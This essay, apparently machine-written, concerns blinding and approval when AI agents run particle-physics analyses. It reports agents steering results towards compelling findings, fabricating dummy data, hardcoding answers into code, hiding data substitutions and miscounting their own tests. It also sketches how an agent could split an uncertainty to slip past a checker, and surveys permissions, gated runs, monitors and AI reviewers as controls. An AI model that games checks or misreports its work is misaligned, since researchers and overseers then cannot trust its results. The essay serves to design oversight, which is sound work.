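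Whether an agent skews its analysis depends on both the model and the kind of pressure. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents saw more of them, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, the groups diverged again with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Yet GPT-6-Luna reported a false finding in 97 of 99 datasets when the prompt asked for a compelling finding.

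None of these experiments used collider data. A prompt that asks for the value of a signal strength puts less pressure on an agent than one that asks for something compelling, so 97 out of 99 is probably far too pessimistic for a measurement. A search for a new particle is closer to the employment trial, because an excess is the compelling finding. In both cases, the evidence is strong enough that nobody should assume an agent will ignore a result it can see.

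### Knowing the answer in advance

When the data are new, the agent knows no more than the physicists about what the signal region contains. Both may know what theory predicts, so an agent that expects a signal strength of 1 is in the same position as a graduate student who expects the same value.

With published data, an agent may have seen the result in training or may find it online within seconds. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent repeat a published simulation study of Higgs bosons decaying to two Z bosons at CEPC, a proposed electron–positron collider. The agent had to reproduce a number called I₃, which tests whether the two Z bosons are more strongly correlated than classical physics allows.

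The agent was instructed not to use the published values as targets, but no technical barrier kept it from reading them. It was also told to work through the local copy of the paper to reconstruct the method. Gao and colleagues call the exercise "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded". They fixed the definitions, cuts and random seeds before the formal comparison and changed nothing afterwards. The agent's values were within about 2% of all four published values.

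An agent should agree about that well whether it repeated the simulation honestly or steered towards the published numbers during development. Gao and colleagues could have distinguished the two cases by giving the agent a decoy, such as a copy of the paper with every value of I₃ raised by 10%. A result near the false values would have exposed the steering, while one near the true values would have been reassuring, although the agent might have remembered those from training.

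In the second half of the study, there was no published answer for the agent to steer towards. It had to work out why the simulated detector distorted I₃, and it found that the largest single contribution came from requiring muons to be isolated from other particles.

Recognising a dataset doesn't always bias an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues also used the data from a famous 1994 study of minimum wages by the economists Card and Krueger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned that study in 18.7% of its logs and GPT-6.1-Sol never did, yet of the two, only Claude showed no sign of choosing its analysis by the result. The test only detects choices that depend on the data, so an agent that always returned to the published method because it knew what result that method gave would also have passed. That explanation is unlikely here, because Claude behaved the same way after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised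 the variable names, scales and years.

Data are harder to disguise in particle physics. An agent that finds a tall peak at 91 GeV will recognise the Z boson whatever the column is called. Adding a secret offset to the final number, as in blinded precision measurements, better helps keep remembered values from influencing the analysis, provided that the agent can't access the program that holds the offset.

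Another solution is to choose a task in which knowing the answer does no harm. Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, had agents analyse Higgs decays to two photons in public ATLAS data. Any language model has learned that this signal exists. But the agents only had to maximise the expected significance, and the physicists didn't report an observed one, so the agents had no measured answer to steer towards. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead took their questions from two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

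### Looking early

Physicists stay out of the signal region mostly by convention, and anyone who looked early would risk losing the trust of colleagues they may work with for decades. An agent has no reputation to lose, though the physicist who runs it does. How well agents follow instructions therefore has to be measured, and the results so far are mixed.

To detect early looks at the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that hadn't used those labels should not score much above 80% or 70%. In 40 runs, they found no case of a system training on the test data. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. In seven of the 40 runs, the system broke the protocol by using only part of the supplied data or making up its own. In three of those seven, it reported a perfect score. Some of the resulting papers didn't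 disclose the substitution.

Physics agents have also done this. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues ran each of three analysis steps 219 times, and the agent made up dummy data in 23 of the 657 trials. An automatic comparison with a reference solution caught these cases, but a new analysis has no reference solution.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days for each of two research projects, with explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get AI reviews and how long the paper could be. The agents broke all three kinds of rule, and both papers were longer than a conference would accept. A repeat of one project with a different model had nearly all the same failures. The agents gained nothing by breaking these rules, so they seem to have lost track of them over a long task. An agent could lose track of an instruction to stay out of the signal region in the same way, even if it has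 no stake in the answer.

An agent can sometimes gain from bad behaviour. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two agents, Codex and Claude, on the task of improving a program's score on recordings of Quran recitation. The programs from three Codex runs contained between 19 and 41 six-digit constants, many of them apparently answers that Codex had copied into the code. The programs from three Claude runs contained none. Six runs are too few to rank the models, but the difference shows that good behaviour in one agent doesn't guarantee it in another.

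An agent's own report is also poor evidence of whether it looked at the blinded data. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on seven models, used the code to determine whether an agent had cheated and separately assessed whether its report disclosed the conflict.

File permissions make most of this irrelevant. Somebody other than the agent prepares a copy of the data without the signal region, and the agent works from an account that can open only that copy. A separate program with access to all the data later runs the finished code. If the agent forgets the rule against looking at the signal region or writes a faulty cut, it gets an error or an empty plot. Restricting access also blocks indirect routes to the hidden data, such as the default setting that makes CMS's software fit the observed data before it calculates an expected limit.

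The lock has to block every route to the data. JFC's agents analysed public CMS data, and an agent with an internet connection could download the missing events. Gunsilius and colleagues confined each agent to its own folder and gave it no web-search tool, but they relied on an instruction to limit its remaining internet access to technical documentation. An agent that runs under a physicist's own account can open whatever the physicist can.

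Preparing a separate copy of the data for each analysis takes work, and the team needs a new copy whenever it moves the boundary of its signal region. For a single agent, a short script can do this. With permissions in place, an agent can be blinded more securely than an ATLAS or CMS physicist, who normally needs access to the shared data for other work.

### Counting the attempts

An LHC search takes a team a year or more, so few teams could complete 20 versions and publish the best. Agents can do this quickly and for little money. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, one agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 to fit 100 models and report one. Twenty such agents would cost about $34. JFC's analyses take around ten hours each, so running 20 in a row would take a little over a week.

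Suppose there is no signal and an agent completes 20 independent analyses. Each gives an excess or a deficit drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the 20 results is close to zero, but the largest excess is typically about 1.9σ.

| Independent analyses with no signal | Average size of the largest excess | Chance that at least one reaches 2σ | Chance that at least one reaches 3σ |
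|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 20 | 1.9σ | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | nearly 100% | 74% |

Someone who sees only the best of the 20 analyses cannot tell it from a single planned analysis. If the approver knows that there were 20, the correction is simple. A 3σ excess has a p-value of 0.00135, so the chance that the best of 20 is at least that large is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^20, or about 2.7%, which is equivalent to only about 1.9σ.

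Real attempts on the same data aren't independent, because they share most of their events. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the average largest excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the largest excess in 20 attempts averages about 0.9σ, compared with 1.9σ if the attempts were independent. Correcting for 20 independent attempts would then be too harsh, but some correction would still be needed.

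An agent can try 1,000 selections on simulated events and keep the one with the best expected sensitivity without biasing the observed result, because none of those attempts uses the hidden data. Being able to run many analyses quickly is an advantage at that stage. So the gate needs to count only complete analyses that produced a result from the signal region, but it must count all of them, including those that someone abandoned, ran with another model or started from a different prompt.

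Leaving the agent to count its own tests would be a mistake. In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol reported trying 26 specifications and multiplied its smallest p-value by 26, which raised it from 0.027 to 0.70. Gunsilius and colleagues then ran Sol 200 times on versions of the same data with the treatment shuffled at random, and its count ranged from 12 to 1,252 tests. In the employment trials, Sol, Luna, Sonnet and Opus never returned the corrected p-value as their main finding.

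Reviewers also can't tell from the final report how many attempts an agent made. Of the 160 analyses that agents with opposing beliefs chose to report, 137 passed an AI review for major errors. Most human reviewers also accepted 31 of a sample of 40. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and the reviewers hadn't seen the other 99 models the agent had fitted.

Logs help reviewers find flaws in agents' research. Luo and colleagues had a language model check agents' projects for four kinds of flaw, with the flaw in question present half of the time. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly reported a flaw in 30% of sound projects.

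If an agent can reach the hidden data only through a program it doesn't control, that program can number every request, save the code and the result, and block a second run without a new approval. This can work better than having an auditor read logs afterwards. CMS has a similar system for people, an internal database that lists every analysis, but it can't count how often a team has looked at its own plots. Limiting the agent to one run also avoids disputes over how much to correct for overlapping attempts.

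### Undoing a look

A physicist can't forget the signal region after seeing it, but an agent's knowledge of a result is only in its context and the files it has written, since the model normally doesn't change while the agent works. If someone saves both before the unblinding and restores them afterwards, the restored agent has no record of the result. Gunsilius and colleagues did this on a large scale. They gave each new agent an identical copy of the original agent's folder, with nothing in it to show that this was a repeat. They also had to adjust the sample sizes in the documentation, because early agents had noticed that they didn't match the data.

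JFC would need the same care, because a single line containing the unblinded signal strength in its shared log would reveal the result to every later agent.

A restored agent can behave differently from the original. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero and still got varying results from identical inputs. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran an agent 20 times on the same immigration data, 13 runs led with the original analysis and seven led with something else. So the gate has to count each restart that goes on to use the hidden data as a new attempt, not a continuation of the original.

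Restoring an agent also requires access to the same model. Luo and colleagues had to replace the model that wrote The AI Scientist's code because Anthropic had withdrawn it. A collaboration that wanted to repeat an agent's work two years later could have the same problem, and by then the published result might be in the training data of any replacement.

It is simpler never to show the agent the result. Once the analysis is ready, the separate program runs the frozen code and sends the output only to the reviewers. If they suspect a mistake, they can ask the agent to look for it, and the agent can't choose a correction for its effect on the result. JFC's agent could have reconsidered its top-quark background this way, without knowing that the signal strength had come out low.

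The reviewers' questions could still reveal what result they expect. If they ask about backgrounds only when a result looks too low, the agent will find only the errors whose correction raises it. The reviewers can prevent this by writing a list of checks before unblinding and having the agent carry out every one, whatever the result.

Restarts can also measure how much an agent's choice depended on the outcome. Gunsilius and colleagues draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished program on each. They then start a fresh agent on some of the subsamples where the program gives a p-value at least as small as the original one, and on some where it doesn't. If fresh agents choose the original analysis in a fraction a of the favourable subsamples and a fraction b of the others, the corrected p-value is

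p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

When a and b are equal, the choice didn't depend on the result and the formula gives back p. In the minimum-wage data, Luna's original p-value was 0.0252. Fresh agents chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected value is 0.043.

In the employment trials, this correction reduced the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it also made real effects harder to detect. When the economists added an effect that a test planned in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it only half the time.

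Replays would take a lot of running time in physics. The employment trials needed 640 fresh agents for every original analysis. At JFC's ten hours each, that is about nine months of running time, though many could run at once. Hiding the signal region takes far less time, and it prevents the bias instead of estimating it afterwards. Replays make more sense when somebody has already unblinded the analysis and the bias can no longer be prevented.

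### What technical controls can't reach

The table compares an agent that has only instructions with one whose access to the data is controlled by permissions and a separate program.

| Premise | Physicists | Agents with instructions only | Agents with technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst doesn't know the answer | True for new data | True for new data, often false for published data | Partly restored by a secret offset or an unpublished question |
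| The analyst won't look early | Usually true, by convention | Unreliable | Restored, if the agent has no other route to the data |
| There are few complete attempts | True, because each takes so long | False | Restored, if the program limits and records every run |
| A look can't be undone | True | False if someone saved the earlier state | No longer a problem, since the agent can stay blind |

All of these controls apply to the agent, not the physicist in charge, who may still know the published value, hold the password to the full data and decide which run to present. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude this problem from their method by assuming that nobody changes the prompt after seeing a result.

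That assumption often fails in practice. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company's staff analyse tests of different versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable results. Some staff had asked for this kind of help. One wanted to know whether the result was significant in any seven-day period, and another wanted valid reasons to remove a particular date. The company now audits finished sessions for such requests and for exclusions that the agent proposed itself.

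A physicist could make the same requests after unblinding, so the record of runs and prompts has to be kept where neither the agent nor the team that wants the result can edit it.

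## A person, a fixed program or a model as approver

Permissions can keep an agent out of the signal region, and a separate program can limit it to one complete run. Someone or something still has to decide when the analysis is ready for that run. JFC gives the decision to a person, but a fixed program or another model could also make it. The requests that ATLAS and CMS reviewers made before unblinding indicate how much of the review each could handle.

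### Which requests a program could settle

A program can decide a question if counting gives the answer or if somebody has set a limit in advance. If the question needs a limit and nobody has set one, the program can only report the number. Other questions need someone who knows the physics to answer them, and sometimes even to think of them.

| Question from the reviews | What a program can do | What remains for a physicist |
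|---|---|---|
| Do any events fall in two regions of the four-lepton search? | Decide: list events that appear twice | Nothing |
| Does the cutflow start from the raw number of simulated events? | Decide: compare the first row with the production record | Nothing |
| Can someone else rerun the stored analysis? | Decide: run it and compare the output | Nothing |
| Does the fit recover an injected signal? | Decide | Choosing the tolerance and the masses to test |
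| Do Zhang's regions contain enough events for the approximate formulas? | Decide: count them | Choosing the minimum |
| Does every comment on the note have a reply? | Decide | Whether the reply answers the comment |
| How far does the fit move each nuisance parameter? | Measure | Whether a large pull has a harmless cause |
| How much does the choice of background model bias the photon result? | Measure, using toys | Whether a bias of 0.2σ is tolerable |
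| Does the uncertainty cover the sideband difference in Sha's search? | Measure the shortfall | Whether "almost" is good enough |
| Why did the four-lepton limits improve by up to a factor of 3.4? | Measure the ratio of old to new limits | Whether the added decays explain it |
| Does the mismodelled Δη matter in the photon measurement? | Repeat the fit with reweighted simulation | Whether the correction is the right one, and what else may be wrong |
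| Why do both resolution variations widen the signal peak? | Flag it, if somebody wrote that check | Finding the cause |
| What if the new particle has a large width? | Nothing until somebody asks | Asking, and designing the study |

The four-lepton list that Fadol presented in November 2022 has eleven entries, counting the follow-up questions. A program could settle five of them and supply the numbers for two more. The other four need a physicist: the width study, two questions about oddities in the signal's shape, and a request to describe the numbers behind the interpretation in terms of extra Higgs bosons.

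Reviewers also spent time on questions that a program could have settled permanently. At the pre-approval talk in October 2022, they asked whether the regions overlapped, and the question came up again at the approval meeting in June 2023. Fadol and colleagues answered that the regions were separate but that the diagram and text needed improvement. At the same meeting, someone asked how the team chose four leptons in an event with six. That question requires thinking about what the particles decay to, and no general-purpose checker would have raised it.

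A question can move up the table if somebody sets a threshold. The photon team had a limit of 0.2 for its bias, so a program could have checked the bias against that limit. Sha's reviewers had no limit for the sideband difference. Setting a threshold takes the same judgement, but the physicist makes it once, before seeing the number.

### Fixed programs

A program applies the same limit to every team, which committees don't always do. In the four-lepton search, the conveners first required an answer about large widths, then let the team unblind without one, with a conference approaching. A program would have kept the data blinded until the team answered, regardless of its schedule. That might have been too strict, since the answer left the main result intact.

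Programs can also make comparisons that no reviewer has time for. Four days after his first answers, Fadol (2022) gave the fitted signal for each injection test, instead of the upper limit, in *Follow-up studies for questions raised during the closure talk*. At all three pairs of masses tested for particle A, the fit returned exactly the 1, 5 or 10 fb that the team had put in, which a program could have checked and passed in a second.

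The new numbers also help explain the strange limit of 10.030 fb at masses of 2090 and 1000 GeV. For a signal this large, the 95% limit should be roughly the fitted value plus 1.64 times its uncertainty. The fit gave 10.0 fb with an upper uncertainty of 0.52 fb, so the limit should have been about 10.9 fb. At three other pairs of masses, the same rule comes within 0.2 fb of the limit in the slides. The fit was evidently sound, and the error was in the limit calculation or the typing. Typing 10.030 instead of 10.830 would explain it. A short script that compared the two tables would have caught the error.

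Checks of this sort can run after every change to an analysis. In *Analysis Review Process Proposal and Discussion*, Armstrong (2026) proposed something similar for CLAS, a nuclear physics collaboration at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, whose members had brought up how long review committees take to respond. Each reviewer's question would become a tracked item on a code server, linked to the change that answers it, and the item would close when a reviewer approves the change. The server would also rebuild the analysis note automatically.

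A program only finds the errors its author expected. JFC's check for bad fits did not flag a fit that was far too good, and CMS's datacard checker never compares the model with data.

An agent can also learn to satisfy the check without fixing the problem. For example, an agent could get the arbitrary 35% uncertainty in JFC's Higgs analysis past the 10% limit of CMS's checker by replacing it with thirteen independent uncertainties of 9.7% each. Added in quadrature, they come to

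9.7% × √13 ≈ 35%,

so the fit would behave almost exactly as before, and the warning would disappear. There is no sign that JFC's agents did anything like this. An agent told to remove all warnings could still arrive at it without any intention to deceive, since splitting an uncertainty into its sources is often good practice. Hidden tests, such as the sealed simulated worlds, are harder to satisfy in this way because the agent can't try them out beforehand.

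### How carefully people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent measurement of how people handle an agent's requests. Claude Code, the program that JFC runs on, normally asks the user before it executes a command. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one of these prompts contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

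Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked on an artificial project, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A physicist whose name will be on the paper has much more reason to be careful.

Usage figures suggest that people look harder at bigger decisions. Users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. An unblinding request is more like a plan, since it comes once per analysis, with a long document to support it. But rejecting a plan doesn't prove that the user read it closely, because they may just want something else. Approving requests would also soon become routine for a physicist who started twenty runs a month.

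Even people who read the whole document miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 review of agents in science, summarises controlled trials in which journal reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. If each reviewer independently finds 30% of the errors, two together miss 49%, and a committee of four, like the one for the CMS photon measurement, misses 24%. A real committee probably does better, because its members work on the analysis for months, can demand new studies and hear one another's questions.

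Collaboration reviewers also know things that are hard to find in print. For example, many types of analysis have characteristic mistakes that an experienced reviewer would look for at once. Moreno and colleagues point out that collaborations keep their internal reviews private, so models have probably not learned from them.

Agents may invent their results, a problem that reviewers of human research seldom face. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system whose developers recruited human experts to review its papers because they considered existing AI reviewers unable to detect fabricated citations and results. The developers also audited the files behind each paper. The audit makes sense because the human reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues couldn't tell from a report how many alternatives the agent had tried.

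### How many flaws models find

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a wrong digit to a conclusion that contradicted the abstract. The team then gave the papers to twelve AI reviewers, including its own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers and looks up the cited papers. The table gives the share of the errors in the astrophysics papers that each of five reviewers found.

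| Reviewer | Numerical | Mathematical | Citations | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 80% | 74% | 47% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 80% | 76% | 18% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 91% | 71% | 27% | 56% | 61% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 42% | 19% | 9% | 44% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 13% | 2% | 4% | 27% | 12% |

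The best of these rates are more than twice what the human reviewers achieved in the older trials, although the errors and papers were different. Newer models would probably do better still. The instructions also matter: the two rows for Claude Code come from the same model with the same tools, and detailed instructions alone doubled its detection rate. With the one-sentence prompt it read the paper and replied, whereas with the detailed instructions it also wrote scripts to check the numbers. Even then it never fetched a cited paper, although it could have. An approval procedure should therefore force the checks to run instead of leaving them to the reviewer's discretion.

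The types of error reviewers find matter as much as the totals. The ten reviewers that found a meaningful number of errors in the astrophysics papers caught, on average, 54% of typos and similar slips, but 41% of cases where evidence was invented or methods didn't match the results. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a harder test, with one logical error in each of 115 papers, in which its best system found 27% of the errors. That system used a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models. Some of its failures occurred because it noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review.

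Zubeldia and colleagues tested only errors that somebody could locate in the text and left out missing controls and inadequate experiments, the closest equivalents to the last rows of the table of reviewers' requests. A four-lepton note that never mentioned wide particles would contain no false sentence for a model to find.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, against 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human had raised. But the models also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, and one of the main causes was not knowing a subfield's usual practices. That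 is a serious weakness in a collaboration with hundreds of unwritten conventions.

If an agent had to act on every flag, false alarms would also sometimes lead it to replace a correct formula with a wrong one. In the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of the flags from the capable reviewers were clearly wrong. The share was 30% for mathematical flags from the leading models, and 67% in the machine-learning papers.

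Models are also vulnerable to a persuasive manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, a 2026 study of how AI authors and AI reviewers adapt to each other, cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. It also cites newer figures for the audit by Luo and colleagues, in which access to the working files raised a model's accuracy from 54% to 82%. A model reviewer should therefore read the code and logs even when the note is convincing.

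### Errors that the agent and its reviewer share

A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent adds little protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept it is

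p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. Using one method of reading models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the share to 4.2%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, using different families lowered the share from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method and raised it slightly with another. Choosing a more accurate reviewer therefore helps more than choosing one from a different company.

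Adding more models has the same limitation. If every pair of n reviewers has a correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. A hundred such models would be worth only 2.5. All nine were wrong together on 5% of the questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth 3.5 votes, and changing the model family or the style of the prompt didn't eliminate the shared errors.

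Correlated errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as capability increases, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. JFC's main runs used one model for every role. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, its panel of five before partial unblinding would be equivalent to about two independent reviewers. Their different instructions may make them more independent than that, but nobody has measured it.

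Combining different methods seems to work better than combining different models. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions missed almost unrelated numerical errors, with a correlation of about 0.04. Claude Code alone missed 9%, and the two together would have missed about 2%. The test had only 45 numerical errors, so that estimate could easily be off by a few points. Human reviewers differ from each other even more. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two humans.

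### Hiding the result from the approver

BABAR's reviewers were blind along with the analysts, but JFC's approver isn't blind, because the approval request includes the result from 10% of the signal region. In the Higgs measurement, that partial result was strongly correlated with the full result.

An approver who never touches the analysis can still bias it, even if every change they request is reasonable. Suppose the results from defensible versions of an analysis scatter around the predicted value with a typical spread of 0.5σ, where σ is the stated uncertainty. The approver passes any version with a result above the prediction and sends any version below it back for one round of changes, which amounts to drawing another version at random. Half the analyses pass at once, with results averaging 0.4σ above the prediction. The rest average out at the prediction after the changes. Overall,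 the results are 0.2σ too high, which is the most bias the CMS photon team was prepared to tolerate.

An AI model with access to the Standard Model prediction may, just like a person, check a result more closely if it differs from that prediction. A program with fixed limits doesn't have this problem unless one of the limits applies to the result itself.

The simplest solution is to remove the signal strength from the approval request. The approver could still see the pulls, the goodness of fit and the agreement in the control regions. ATLAS's four-lepton team did something similar when it showed its reviewers pulls from fits that held the signal fixed. The approver could still infer something about the signal from some of these numbers, because a strong signal that the model doesn't allow for will make the fit worse.

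An approver who can't see the partial result can't notice if it is absurd, but a program can check for that. Before the partial run, the team could set very wide limits, say five standard deviations either side of the expected result, and the approver would learn only whether the result fell outside them.

### Should a person make the decision?

Moreno and colleagues think that agents can carry out and review an analysis, but that "the scientific judgment to unblind a result should not be" automated. They also want people to be publicly accountable for the mistakes of the agents they use. They warn that a polished analysis with a subtle error can be worse than no analysis because it inspires unwarranted confidence.

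The best argument against this view is that if physicists have written down every condition for unblinding, someone only has to confirm that the analysis meets them, and programs do that more reliably than people. The Dark Energy Survey team unblinded its result after two fixed tests had passed. A person approving at that point could only make exceptions to the conditions, and the physicist hoping for a result is the most likely to want one.

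On this view, accountability doesn't require a person to approve each unblinding. The physicists who write the conditions can answer for them, much as engineers answer for an automatic brake. A human signature may also give readers more confidence than it deserves, as the approval of JFC's Higgs analysis suggests. As agents produce more analyses, human approvers will give each request less attention.

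For some analyses, a fixed program is enough. If a collaboration has already approved an analysis and wants to run the same code on another year of data, a program could reasonably unblind the data after confirming that the code is identical and the control regions still agree.

For a new analysis, the argument fails at its first step, because nobody has a complete list of conditions. Before the reviewers of the four-lepton search saw the analysis, no list would have included a concern about wide particles, and the concern about Δη in the photon measurement arose from the particular background in that measurement. Anthropic's classifier is also a weaker precedent than its 89% suggests, because its developers could describe in advance what a dangerous command looks like, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. JFC's experience shows that one person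 with a seven-item summary is a poor check, which is a reason to improve the human review before abandoning it.

No published experiment has given people, programs and models the same flawed collider analyses and compared which flaws each finds. If models identified issues like that of wide particles as often as experienced reviewers do, accountability would be the main reason to have a person decide on new analyses. For now, a person who is independent of the team and blind to the result should make that decision.

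### A combination, and the hours it takes

The evidence favours giving each approver the part it does best. A fixed program goes first and can block a request but never approve one. It answers the questions in the table that it can decide and measures the quantities that need a judgement. Two model reviewers that use different methods then read the code and logs as well as the note, and flag possible problems. The agent has to respond to the flags but doesn't have to act on them, since some will be wrong. Finally, two physicists from outside the team, who haven't seen any result from the signal region, read the note, the measurements and the flags. If both approve, a separate program runs the frozen code on the hidden data.

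Two physicists catch more errors than one because human reviewers notice different things. If each reviewer independently caught 30% of errors, two would catch 51% and three would catch 66%. To keep reviewers attentive, the collaboration could occasionally send them a request with a planted mistake and record whether they find it.

The human part takes by far the most time. JFC's analysis notes are meant to run 50 to 100 pages. Skepthical raised about seven flags on a typical 13-page astrophysics paper with no planted errors, so it might raise 40 on a 75-page note. Scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues took 469 hours to judge 2,960 criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes each.

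| Task for the two physicists | Basis | Hours for both |
|---|---|---|
| Read the note | 75 pages, assuming 5 minutes a page | 12.5 |
| Judge the models' flags | 40 flags at 9.5 minutes, divided between them | 6.3 |
| Discuss the open questions and decide | Assuming 3 hours each | 6 |
| Total | | about 25 |

A second round after changes would add to this, and an unfamiliar method could easily double it. By comparison, Skepthical costs $2.41 and takes 24 minutes per astrophysics paper. Scaled up to the longer note, that would be about $14 and a little over two hours.

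Twenty-five hours of review is far less than a CMS committee spends on an analysis over several months, but more than twice the ten hours JFC needs to produce one. A physics group with 20 hours a week for reviewing could decide on about 40 requests a year, while a single agent working without a break could submit more than 800. Moreno and colleagues expect human review to become one of the main bottlenecks, and they welcome this because thinking would then limit progress more than programming does. Before agents start work, the group would have to choose which analyses deserve a review, as CMS conveners already do when a team proposes a topic.
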